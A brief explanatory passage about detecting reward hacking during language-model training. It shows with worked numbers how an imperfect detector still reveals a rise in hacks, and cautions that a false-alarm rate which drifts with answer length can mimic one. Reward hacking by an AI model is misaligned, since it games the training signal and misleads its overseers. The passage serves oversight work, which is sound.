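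A detector can reveal a change during training even if most of the texts it flags are sound. Suppose it flags 90 percent of hacks and 5 percent of sound texts. If hacks rise from 1 to 5 percent of the policy's output, the share of flagged texts rises from 5.85 to 9.25 percent, an increase that is easy to see in a batch of 10,000. This works only if the false alarm rate stays at 5 percent as the policy changes. If longer answers set off more false alarms and the policy's answers are growing longer, the share of flagged texts will rise even if hacking doesn't, so someone still has to read a sample of them.
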